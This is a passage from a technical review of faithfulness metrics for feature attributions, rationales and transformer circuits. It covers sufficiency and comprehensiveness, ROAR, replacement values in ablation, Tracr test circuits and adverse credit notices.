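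Ablating $\{a, c\}$ instead, with the rest of the model intact, lowers the score by only 0.2, because $b$ takes over from $a$. The circuit also fails the completeness test from Wang and colleagues, which removes the same components from the circuit and the model and compares their scores. Without $a$, the circuit scores 0.3 and the model scores 0.9, a difference of 0.6.

Recovered performance is a sufficiency test. As *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* describes it, the researcher isolates the circuit and measures whether the model can still do the task. The formulas match too. The ratio $f$ from circuit analysis, with $m$ as the task score, $M$ as the model, $C$ as the circuit and $\varnothing$ as the empty circuit, can be rewritten as

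$$f = 1 - \frac{m(M) - m(C)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

This is Carton and colleagues' normalised sufficiency, applied to components instead of words and not limited to values between 0 and 1. A circuit with $f = 1$ is enough for the task, but that is not evidence that the model needs it.

The circuit equivalent of comprehensiveness is to ablate the circuit and keep everything else, which Khadka did as a control. The circuit $\{a, c\}$ would fail that control, since the model would keep 75% of its performance. Real models also behave like this. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup heads take over when the Name Mover Heads are ablated.

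A test of need can miss components that the model uses. Ablating either $a$ or $b$ alone has no effect, so a researcher who tested one component at a time would conclude that the model uses neither. Ablating both would correct this mistake, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which components back each other up.

### How often real metrics disagree

The three-feature model proves only that metrics can disagree. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) measured how much metrics disagree in practice in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They used one image classifier that was 86% accurate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and evaluated heatmaps for 10,000 test images. The heatmaps came from four attribution methods and from an edge detector, which marks outlines in the image without using the classifier.

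One of their metrics was AOPC, the average fall in the score as pixels are replaced. They computed it twice, first replacing the most relevant pixels first and then starting with the least relevant. With a good heatmap, the score should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The two rankings were nearly opposite. Gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best when the most relevant pixels were replaced first. When the least relevant were replaced first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, SHAP came third and gradient × input came last.

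Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons for the reversal. The first is that edge detectors assign low relevance to large areas of plain colour, where replacing pixels removes little information. The test checks whether the low-ranked pixels are unimportant, and in plain areas they usually are, so a heatmap can score best on this test without containing any information about the model. The second reason is that SHAP and gradient × input assign negative relevance to pixels that count against the class, so those pixels are removed first. Removing them should raise the score, but the classifier was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, which left almost no room for a rise. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 80% or less, both methods did better than a random order.

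They also compared the metrics image by image. AOPC (most relevant first) had a correlation of between 0.00 (for SHAP) and 0.34 (for plain gradients) with a third metric, which correlates each pixel's relevance with the effect of changing that pixel alone. The two versions of AOPC had correlations of between 0.11 and 0.77 with each other. These positive values seem to show that the versions disagree, since a high AOPC is good in one and bad in the other. This is probably because the model's confidence drops quickly on some images whichever pixels the tester replaces.

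Even a single metric did not rank the methods consistently across images. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if it is random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value here was 0.48. This is limited evidence against the metrics, because even a perfect metric would have a low alpha if the methods' true order of faithfulness varied from image to image. Either way, a method's average score is a poor guide to which heatmap to trust for a particular image. The researchers stress that they tested one model on one task, and that their results show what can go wrong, not how metrics behave in general.

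The conflict in the three-feature model also occurs with text. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) used four methods to explain a classifier's prediction for a short film review, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Sufficiency ranked word omission (occlusion for text) first and LIME last. Another metric, the smallest fraction of words that must be removed to change the predicted class, ranked LIME first and word omission last. Sufficiency tests what is enough for the prediction, while the other metric tests what the prediction depends on.

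Chan and colleagues introduced diagnosticity to choose between six metrics. Diagnosticity is how often a metric rates a real attribution as more faithful than random numbers. They drew 8,000 pairs of attributions for each combination of three datasets and two models. With the language model BERT, comprehensiveness rated the real attribution as more faithful 77% of the time, sufficiency 74% and the smallest-fraction metric 68%. A metric that only checks whether removing the top word changes the predicted class did so 8% of the time, mostly because removing one word rarely changes the class, so real and random attributions usually tie. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are also quick to compute.

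That recommendation doesn't settle which of the two metrics to use when their results conflict. Both can be good at distinguishing real attributions from random numbers and still rank two real attributions in opposite orders. Diagnosticity scores also vary a lot between studies. Zhao and Aletras's scores for the normalised versions of these two metrics were only about half as high. They found that diagnosticity depended more on the task than on the attribution method, and that different metrics ranked different methods as best.

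The problem also arises with tabular data. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) compares metrics for explanations of individual classifications and reports that the metrics disagree, which leaves users unsure how to choose the most faithful explanation.

### Explanations damaged on purpose

Checking whether a metric is wrong requires explanations whose quality is already known, because disagreement between two metrics does not show whether either is wrong. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) used a model that let the researchers work out each explanation's real fidelity and compare it with the metrics' results. Shanklin and colleagues quote its conclusion that some metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

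Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, damaged the explanations themselves. They first turned each explanation into one curve per feature, giving the effect of each value the feature can take. A curve for age, for example, might add 0.1 to the prediction at 30 and subtract 0.2 at 60. Adding up the curves gives a simple predictor. Their proposed metric is this predictor's $R^2$ on new data, which is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that it accounts for. Only the overall level is fitted, so a flexible predictor cannot make up for a poor explanation.

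Suppose each feature in the three-feature model is present in half of the inputs, independently of the others. By this metric, effects of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 reproduce 71% of the variance in the score, while effects of 0, 0 and 0.2 reproduce only 13%. No set of separate effects can do better than 71%, because the rest comes from the overlap between $a$ and $b$. Selbæk and Hammer consider this limit the main advantage of their approach, which can distinguish a poor explanation from a model that no sum of separate effects could describe well. They prove this only for independent features.

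The study used 13 real datasets, four types of model and four explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME. For the same model and data, its metric's ranking of the four methods had an average correlation of 0.45 with the ranking by faithfulness correlation and 0.43 with the ranking by infidelity. This is only moderate agreement, although the metrics are supposed to measure much the same thing.

The damage test then added random noise to the curves, or shuffled each curve's effect sizes so that they were attached to the wrong feature values. An undamaged explanation should always score better than its damaged version. The table gives the share of cases in which it did; guessing would give 0.5. The noise levels are relative to the spread of each curve, and sparseness measures how far an attribution concentrates on a few features.

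| Metric | Noise at half the spread | Noise at twice the spread | Shuffled curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Predictor built from the explanation | 0.932 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.291 |

Sparseness was not designed to measure faithfulness, so its failure matters only to people who read a better score as a sign of a better explanation. The result for infidelity is more serious, because although it detected heavy noise well, it scored the undamaged explanation as better than the shuffled one in only 35% of cases. Selbæk and Hammer suspect that infidelity depends mostly on the size of the attributions, which shuffling preserves.

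The way the study computed infidelity may also have contributed. It changed the inputs by small random amounts, with a standard deviation one fifth of the feature's own. Yeh and colleagues proved that the gradient is the best attribution for tiny changes, but SHAP values and the other contributions in this study measure a feature's effect relative to an average. Take the model $f(x) = 2x$ with an average input of 4. At $x = 10$, the contribution is $2 \times (10 - 4) = 12$, but the gradient is 2. If that mismatch explains the result, infidelity was measuring how well the contributions served as gradients, and nobody had claimed they were gradients. The test would then be evidence against using infidelity with these explanations, and weaker evidence against infidelity itself.

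Selbæk and Hammer caution that they damaged the curves and then computed three of the six tested metrics from attributions derived from those curves. If they had damaged the attributions first, the metrics might have ranked differently. In their test, their own metric was not reliably better or worse than faithfulness correlation.

### Three choices behind every metric

Researchers have responded to this disagreement mainly by looking for the most reliable metric. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the question of what would justify using one metric over another for a particular purpose comes first. They begin by proving that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can each reverse the ranking given by either of the others. In their four-feature example, three attributions explain the same prediction, and each ranks first on a different metric. Adding a feature never lowers the model's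 score, so the reversals do not depend on unusual behaviour.

They then write each metric as the result of three choices. A *comparison* is an altered input on which the tester runs the model. An *assessment* is a rule for how far the model's response to that input counts in the explanation's favour. *Aggregation* combines the assessments into one number. In their notation, with $e$ for the explanation, $x$ for the input and $s$ for the model's score,

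$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\, \ell(\omega; s) \,\big]$$

Here $\nu$ determines which comparisons $\omega$ the tester makes and how often, $\ell$ is the assessment and $\mathcal{A}$ is the aggregation. For the sufficiency of $\{a\}$ in the three-feature model, the only comparison is the input with $a$ alone, so there is nothing to aggregate. The assessment is the score on that input minus the original score, $0.7 - 0.9 = -0.2$. Subtracting in this order reverses the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better.

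Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight metrics in this form. Six appear in earlier sections. The other two, PGI and PGU, measure the "prediction gap" after small random changes to the important and unimportant features, respectively.

| What the metric tests | Metric | Comparison | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting changes | Infidelity | Make a chosen change to the input | The predicted change in the score is close to the real one | Mean |
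| Predicting changes | Faithfulness correlation | Replace random sets of features, all of one size | Sets with larger attributions cause larger drops | Correlation |
| Being needed | Comprehensiveness | Remove the rationale | The score drops | None needed |
| Being needed | AOPC | Replace more and more of the top features | The score drops | Mean |
| Being needed | PGI | Disturb the top features | The score changes in either direction | Mean |
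| Being enough | Sufficiency | Keep only the rationale | The score stays high | None needed |
| Being enough | Insertion | Restore more and more of the top features to a blurred image | The score is high | Mean |
| Being enough | PGU | Disturb everything except the top features | The score hardly changes | Mean |

Each rewritten metric ranks all explanations in the same order as the original, so the table shows exactly where two metrics disagree. Comprehensiveness and AOPC differ only in their comparisons, while PGI differs from AOPC in its assessment as well. If disturbing the top feature raises the score from 0.6 to 0.9, the rise counts in favour of the explanation under PGI but against it under AOPC. In the three-feature model, removing pairs instead of single features changed only the comparisons, yet it reversed the ranking by infidelity.

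Shanklin and colleagues consider three explanations for why the metrics disagree:

- Researchers have rival concepts of faithfulness, as people do of fairness or privacy.
- They share one concept, but it is incomplete, and each metric completes it differently.
- The metrics are imperfect measurements of one quantity, like several thermometers in the same room.

They argue for the second explanation, that the metrics define different quantities. If the metrics were imperfect measurements of one quantity, removing the measurement error should make them agree. But the rewritten versions match the originals exactly, so the disagreement comes from the definitions. The three-feature model supports this point, because its scores are exact and the metrics still disagree. They also argue that the metrics don't reflect rival concepts, because all eight use the same standard of accuracy. Under that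 standard, a claim about the model is accurate if it agrees with the model's scores on the inputs compared.

They also give an argument that doesn't depend on the table. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate. A rationale doesn't show whether its words are supposed to be needed or enough, and an attribution can be a ranking, a prediction of changes or a way to select the top few features. The missing claim has to come from the explanation's purpose. Jacovi and Goldberg had already called the requirement "vague and incomplete" and proposed completing it with the causal account that readers infer.

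*Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly traces disagreements between attribution methods to choices such as the reference value and which changes count as local. It proposes a ten-item checklist so that papers report those choices along with their heatmaps.

If Shanklin and colleagues are right, the low correlations found by Tomsett and colleagues don't show that anything is wrong, because metrics that test different claims need not agree. A metric can still be a bad test of its own claim, and one way to check is to compare its scores for damaged and undamaged explanations.

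### The reasons for denying credit

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on a case where the law requires an explanation. When a lender in the United States denies someone credit, it must send a notice with the "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation of the rules, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and to help applicants learn where they fell short or correct errors in their records.

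Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons. It compares the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in scores among factors such as credit history or recent inquiries. The notice then names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of a fixed length, this is the same as choosing the notice that scores highest on a variant of faithfulness correlation. The procedure therefore includes a faithfulness metric, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately, and Shanklin and colleagues examine two of the choices behind it.

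The first is the reference profile. The notice has to explain why the lender denied the application instead of approving it, which favours a profile just above the approval threshold. One of the regulator's examples similarly uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. This comparison is also the most useful for applicants who want to know what they lacked. The bank's procedure allows such a profile, but its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor.

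The second choice is how to treat factors that interact, and the setting doesn't clearly settle it. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, so the total is 9.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, assigning 2 to each interacting factor, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

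Sufficiency and comprehensiveness favor different notices for this applicant too. Missed payments and inquiries produce 5.5 of the 9.5 by themselves, more than any other pair, so the bank's notice scores best on sufficiency. Removing those two factors also lowers the risk by 5.5, but removing missed payments and high credit use lowers it by 7. The notice would have to name one of the interacting factors to score best on comprehensiveness.

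Shanklin and colleagues argue that notices should not always rank factors by the effect of changing each one alone. This ranking fails when a penalty applies if *either* of two factors is bad. If both are bad, changing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the notice. The function $\max(a, b)$ in the three-feature model has the same structure. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses Shapley values for these notices still has to explain why dividing a joint effect is the right way to choose which reasons to disclose.

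The case is useful because it turns a vague dispute about metrics into specific questions that a regulator could answer. Although its rules are unusually detailed and its purposes are well documented, they settled only one of the two choices the paper examined. The paper left the assessment and the aggregation for future work. Most explanations have no legal text behind them, so their purpose will probably settle less.

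### How far the argument reaches

The argument that all the metrics share one standard covers only metrics that keep the model fixed and use nothing about it except its scores on the original and altered inputs. Any such metric evaluates explanations by the model's outputs, so the common standard is partly a result of how Shanklin and colleagues selected the metrics. They acknowledge that someone could hold a rival concept, on which an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through it, and they limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales. The argument is convincing for the metrics it covers, but it does not show that people who study circuits and people who study heatmaps mean the same thing by "faithful".

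The framework could probably be extended to some circuit tests. For recovered performance, the comparison would be a model with everything outside the circuit ablated, the assessment would be its task score, and the aggregation would be an average over prompts. Completeness is harder to fit in because it compares a damaged circuit with a damaged model, while the framework always compares an altered input with the original.

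The line between an open choice and a measurement error is also unclear. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the reference value for removed features could be either, depending on the setting. If two testers agree on a claim and use different reference values only because neither knows how to remove a word cleanly, they disagree about measurement, and better methods might resolve that.

A more sceptical response is that faithfulness has too many incompatible versions to be worth aiming for. Shanklin and colleagues attribute this view to a 2025 study of graph neural networks, which take networks such as molecules as input. By their account, Azzolin and others concluded in that study that faithfulness may not be "a sensible design goal", at least for some of these models. If an explanation can satisfy one version of faithfulness while failing another, a developer who is told only to make explanations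 faithful doesn't know which version to aim for.

This objection is strong when "faithful" is used without further detail. For example, we can't answer whether $\{a\}$ is a faithful rationale in the three-feature model. The objection is much weaker against specific claims, such as that $\{a\}$ produces 0.7 of the 0.9 by itself and that removing it changes nothing. Both are true and easy to check. The two positions also overlap. Azzolin and others recommend choosing the parameters of a faithfulness metric according to the task, and Shanklin and colleagues want the explanation's use to determine the same kind of choice. They differ mainly on whether faithfulness is still a useful goal after that choice.

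## What should replace the parts that are removed

Two testers who both want to know whether a word was needed for a prediction can get different results if they remove or replace the word in different ways. In the review "The acting was superb and I loved the ending", a tester could delete "superb", which leaves a broken sentence, or replace it with a special mask token, a vector of zeros, or another adjective such as "adequate" or "dreadful". Each choice gives the model a different input, so each can produce a different drop in the score.

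Circuit researchers have the same problem when they replace activations. Suppose an attention head adds 5 to the logit difference on the prompt under study, 4 on average over similar prompts, and 1 on a prompt with different names. If the rest of the network does not react, ablating this head on the prompt under study lowers the logit difference by 5 with zero ablation, by 1 with mean ablation, and by 4 with resample ablation from the prompt with different names.

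### Strange inputs and lost information

The best-known objection to removing input features comes from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018). When a model's accuracy falls on photographs with most of their pixels greyed out, the cause could be the lost information or how different the images are from those the model was trained on.

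They measured how large the second effect can be, using the classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The model's accuracy was 76.68% on normal images and fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every image with a constant value. But a new model trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was therefore still there, and the original model failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like these. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) also reports that both isolated pixels and lost information contribute to the falling score in pixel flipping. A steep deletion curve is thus weak evidence that a heatmap found the right pixels.

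### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester uses an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, and replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour. The tester then trains a model from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop in accuracy means a better attribution. The researchers repeated this with 10% to 90% of the pixels replaced, with five training runs for each percentage.

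The researchers tested retraining on an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so a completely wrong ranking looked good. Retraining fixed this, and accuracy did not fall until all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total, were gone.

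On three collections of photographs, gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a version of the gradient that blocks negative signals) all did worse than a random ranking, whatever share of the pixels the researchers removed. A new model learned more from images missing their supposedly most important pixels than from images missing randomly chosen ones. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which each combine 15 noisy versions of a heatmap, did far better than random. Squaring the values in a single heatmap also lifted the three standard methods slightly above random, so part of their failure may come from ranking large negative values last.

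However, the retrained model is not the model that the heatmaps explain. Suppose "incredible" and "enjoyed" always occur together in a set of reviews, and a model has learned to use only "incredible". A correct attribution gives that word all the credit. If the tester removes "incredible" everywhere and retrains, the new model can learn to use "enjoyed" instead. Its accuracy then does not fall, so the correct attribution fails the test.

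Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two models differ, but argue that when accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. When accuracy does not drop, the inputs may be redundant, so they remove larger and larger shares and look for the point where the last copy of the information disappears. This works if the attribution ranks all the copies highly, but a correct attribution for the review model would give "enjoyed" no credit. *GANMEX* (2020), which uses ROAR in its experiments, describes it as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

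ROAR can also give attributions high scores for reasons unrelated to the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed finished attribution maps without using the model or the data. Such processing cannot add information about the model, yet it often improved the ROAR score. They found that ROAR is biased towards blurry maps, probably because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a new model can compensate for scattered missing pixels more easily than for a missing patch. This may also have helped the two winning methods, which appeared to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels.

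### Better replacements

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that off-distribution inputs are a problem but disagree about why. They argue that when a single trained model's score falls, the cause is clearly the tester's replacement of some features, and that a model trained on such inputs would be a different model.

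Their own objection builds on Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that an explanation should match what people will infer from it. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with the mask token. The mask token never appeared in the classification data, so the model's output for it depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random seed. These factors affect every importance score, because each score is a comparison with that output.

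Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove words:

- deleting them
- replacing them with the mask token
- replacing their vectors with zeros
- blocking the model's attention to them
- averaging the model's predictions over words that a language model considers likely in that position

One study compared replacement methods by removing the same random words with each method and measuring the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa, with ten training runs for each. Since the missing words were the same, the study attributes any difference in accuracy to how strange the altered text was. Accuracy was highest with the mask token and blocked attention. For BERT on sentences from film reviews, accuracy was up to 10.45 percentage points lower with zero vectors than with the mask token. Averaging over likely words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

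The poor result for likely words may also be due to replacements that add misleading information. If a language model fills the gap in "The acting was ___" with "terrible", the sentence is normal but now supports the opposite answer. Accuracy is therefore an imperfect measure of how strange the text is, because misleading replacements also lower it.

For images, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, replaces removed pixels with inpainting, which avoids visual artefacts by estimating the pixels from the rest of the image. Even so, removing pixels in the order Integrated Gradients ranked them lowered the model's score fastest at first, then had little further effect. The review links this pattern to adversarial examples, which are small changes that fool a model, and notes that occlusion and LRP did not have this problem. Realistic replacements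 evidently reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

### Models that expect missing words

Researchers can also train the model on partial inputs, so that the inputs used in testing resemble its training data. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training text with the same label and 50% to 95% of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy on normal texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. Accuracy on partial texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of replacement then made little difference.

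The retrained models also received different faithfulness scores. Comprehensiveness was often much worse, by up to 24 points for the best of many randomly chosen rationales. Hase and colleagues explain that strange inputs easily push an ordinary model to extreme confidence, which makes a good score easier to find. The ranking of methods could also change. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Anchors beat LIME on sufficiency for ordinary models (11.9 points against 20.0, where lower is better), but LIME beat Anchors for the models trained on partial texts (27.1 against 31.0).

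*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applies the same idea to RoBERTa under the name masked fine-tuning. It reports no loss of performance on any of 16 datasets and tests statistically whether the masked texts are still out of distribution. *New Faithfulness-Centric Interpretability Paradigms for Natural Language Processing* (Madsen, 2024) found that the faithfulness of ordinary explanation methods varied with the model and the task, but that the same methods were consistently faithful on the same datasets when the models were fine-tuned on masked texts.

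This works well for someone about to train a model, because the model tested is the one people will use. It does not help with a model already in use, since a version retrained on masked texts is again a different model. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, favour building models this way and point out that it needs no special architecture. They also note that companies usually rely on ready-made models and rarely have the expertise to build interpretable ones, which could limit how many adopt it.

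### Six choices behind a circuit's score

Circuit researchers rarely retrain the network, because they want to understand the one they have. They therefore depend heavily on the choice of replacement, along with several related choices. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, list six:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How finely to divide the network | Layers, attention heads and MLPs, or single neurons |
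| What to ablate | A component's whole output, a single edge, or a complete path from input to output |
| What to put in its place | Zero, noise, a mean, or the value from another prompt |
| Which token positions | All of them, or only specific ones |
| Which direction | Run a normal prompt and destroy the signal, or run a corrupted prompt and restore it |
| Which part of the network | The circuit, or everything outside it |

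They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues then retested the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues had described this circuit as a set of edges, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. Using mean ablation at specific token positions, they reported that the circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the median score at specific positions was well over 100%. Ablating at every position lowered the scores, and so did resample ablation. Depending on these choices, scores could range from below 0% to above 100%. Miller and colleagues think such scores would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in their circuit, and might have led them to include different edges.

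Smaller details also affected the scores. They rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean, and they were higher for prompts that gave the names in one order than in the other. It also mattered whether averaging came before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average of 2 by the model's average of 2.5 gives 80%, but averaging each prompt's ratio, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and their score would have been substantially higher if they had averaged the ratios.

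The scores behind the average also varied widely across prompts. The middle half covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. If the full model's logit difference on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. These outliers are a flaw of the ratio, but the spread in the middle half is a problem with the circuit, which matches the model on average but differs from it on many individual prompts.

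Another of their tests shows how a replacement can push a model towards a wrong answer. The model is given a famous player's name and has to choose their sport from three options. With mean ablation of the whole network, it is right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. With resample ablation it is never right, because the replacement comes from a prompt about a player of a different sport and contains information about that sport. The proposed circuit also scored 0% with resample ablation, although its discoverers had only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact.

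### Two true circuits for one program

Miller and colleagues tried to settle such disputes by checking which ablation finds the true circuit in tiny transformers. The weights of these transformers come from Tracr, a compiler that translates a written program into a network. One program, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the share of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it returns 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

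One edge in this network runs from the input to an attention head, which uses it only for the position of each character. Resample ablation replaces the edge's value with its value on another input. The replacement carries the same positional information, because position does not depend on which characters the input contains. The output therefore does not change, and the edge is left out of the circuit. Zero ablation removes the positional information, which changes the output, so the edge is included.

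This explained an earlier result. Conmy and colleagues had tested three search algorithms, including ACDC, on the compiled programs, and none fully recovered the circuit they counted as correct. That was the zero-ablation circuit, but their algorithms searched with resample ablation or an approximation of it. When Miller and colleagues took the resample-ablation circuit as correct and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges, all three recovered it perfectly. Even when every line of the program is known, which circuit is correct depends on whether working out the position counts as part of the task.

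*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues for mean ablation over resample ablation with paired prompts. If a component is critical for the task but has the same activation on both prompts of a pair, swapping the activations changes nothing, so the test misses the component. Replacing the activation with its mean over many different prompts would reveal it. Critics of mean ablation object that an average can put the network into a state it never otherwise reaches. If a component outputs 1 on half of all prompts and −1 on the other half, its mean of 0 never occurs. The paper accepts that a stricter test would require the circuit to keep working when a component is set to any value it took in training, but reports that this requirement was much harder to meet.

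Zero is the replacement value with the fewest defenders. Li and Subramani point out that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a component. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), zeroing the edges outside a circuit meant zeroing 71% to 95% of all edges, and accuracy fell below 0.4% in models with at least 410 million parameters. The study also shows that the choice of replacement can affect the conclusion. With resample ablation, every model's circuits did slightly better on the range of inputs used to extract them, as if they were specialised for it. This advantage was not statistically significant in any model with mean ablation, and it disappeared with zero ablation. The researchers conclude that it came from the resampled activations rather than real specialisation.

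Another approach, optimal ablation, replaces each component outside the circuit with a constant chosen to keep the circuit's output as close as possible to the full model's. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that the benefit depended on the circuit and the task, and that a closer match to the model's probabilities did not ensure that the circuit made the same mistakes as the model.

### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

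A score that changes with the replacement could still be useful if it ranked circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this on pairs of circuits of the same size. For each circuit they measured faithfulness $F$ on one set of prompts, using the KL divergence with its sign reversed so that higher is better. On a separate set of prompts they measured behaviour $Q$, which is usually how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, mistakes included. Faithfulness misranks a better circuit $B$ and a worse circuit $W$ when

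$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B)$$

Geng and colleagues first edited known circuits by swapping some of their parts for parts outside the circuit, which gave them pairs of circuits to compare without using a search algorithm. On the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete a year with a later one, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of the pairs of edited circuits with resample ablation, 6.2% with mean ablation and 53.4% with zero ablation, which is no better than chance. When zero ablation led to a misranking, the circuit ranked higher was worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points. But zero ablation did better than mean ablation when they compared edited IOI circuits with the original. Faithfulness misranked 3.9% of those pairs with zero ablation and 33.9% with mean ablation.

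They then ran four search methods on four tasks with previously studied circuits and compared the circuits each method found. Edge-SP, the only method not described earlier, uses training to learn which edges to keep.

| Search method | Misranked pairs, resample ablation | Misranked pairs, mean ablation | Misranked pairs, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP (edge attribution patching) | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
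| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Even with resample ablation, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, so a researcher who picks the circuit with the best score will sometimes discard a better one. The circuits wrongly ranked higher were usually only slightly worse, though, by an average of 0.9 to 2.0 points depending on the method. Some of these errors also have little to do with replacement values, because the KL divergence and the rate of matching answers measure different things. When two options are nearly tied, a tiny change in the probabilities can flip the answer, but in other cases even a large change may not.

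The comparison between the three ablations has a more serious limitation. A circuit can only run inside a network with something in place of the missing signals, so Geng and colleagues cannot observe how it behaves by itself. They always measured $Q$ with resample ablation, which probably gives the resample ablation score an advantage over the mean and zero ablation scores, because it is judged against a standard that uses the same replacement method.

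In X-Proportion, for example, a circuit that leaves out positional information would behave perfectly under resample ablation but score low under zero ablation. Ranking a circuit that includes the positional edge above it could count as a misranking by the definition above, even though the circuit with that edge is the one that can do the whole task. It is unclear how many of the reversals under zero ablation are of this kind.

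Geng and colleagues blame the misranking on what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit still take input from components outside it. When replacements change that input, the circuit no longer computes what it computes in the full model. One circuit can then look more faithful than another only because the replacements disrupt it less.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that were misranked on both sets of prompts, with the better circuit ahead by at least 0.5 points. They left the circuits unchanged and restored the full model's signals on some of the edges outside them, trying up to 50 selections of edges for each pair. For 96 pairs, at least one selection reversed the ranking on the first set of prompts and again on the second. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of edges, typically the edges into a single component, was enough.

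This is good evidence that the replacement signals contributed to those errors. Testing on a second set of prompts makes it less likely that the selections worked by luck. Half of the cases came from resample ablation, so taking replacements from real prompts does not prevent the problem. However, the 96 cases do not show how often distortion causes misranking, because the researchers chose pairs with persistent errors and needed only one success in up to 50 attempts. They also warn that restored signals may give a circuit information it would not compute itself, so they use restoration only for diagnosis and do not propose it as a new score.

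### An error or part of the claim

Miller and colleagues conclude that a claim about a circuit includes the choice of replacement, so two replacements can give different results without either being wrong. A researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next should use zero ablation, they say, because it also removes the information that a name is due. A researcher who assumes that a name comes next, and wants to know how the model picks the right one, should use mean ablation over prompts of the same kind.

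The same is true of some replacements for inputs. Replacing "superb" with "adequate" tests why the model classified the review as positive rather than neutral, while replacing it with "dreadful" tests why the model classified it as positive rather than negative. The reference profile in Shanklin and colleagues' credit notices is a similar choice.

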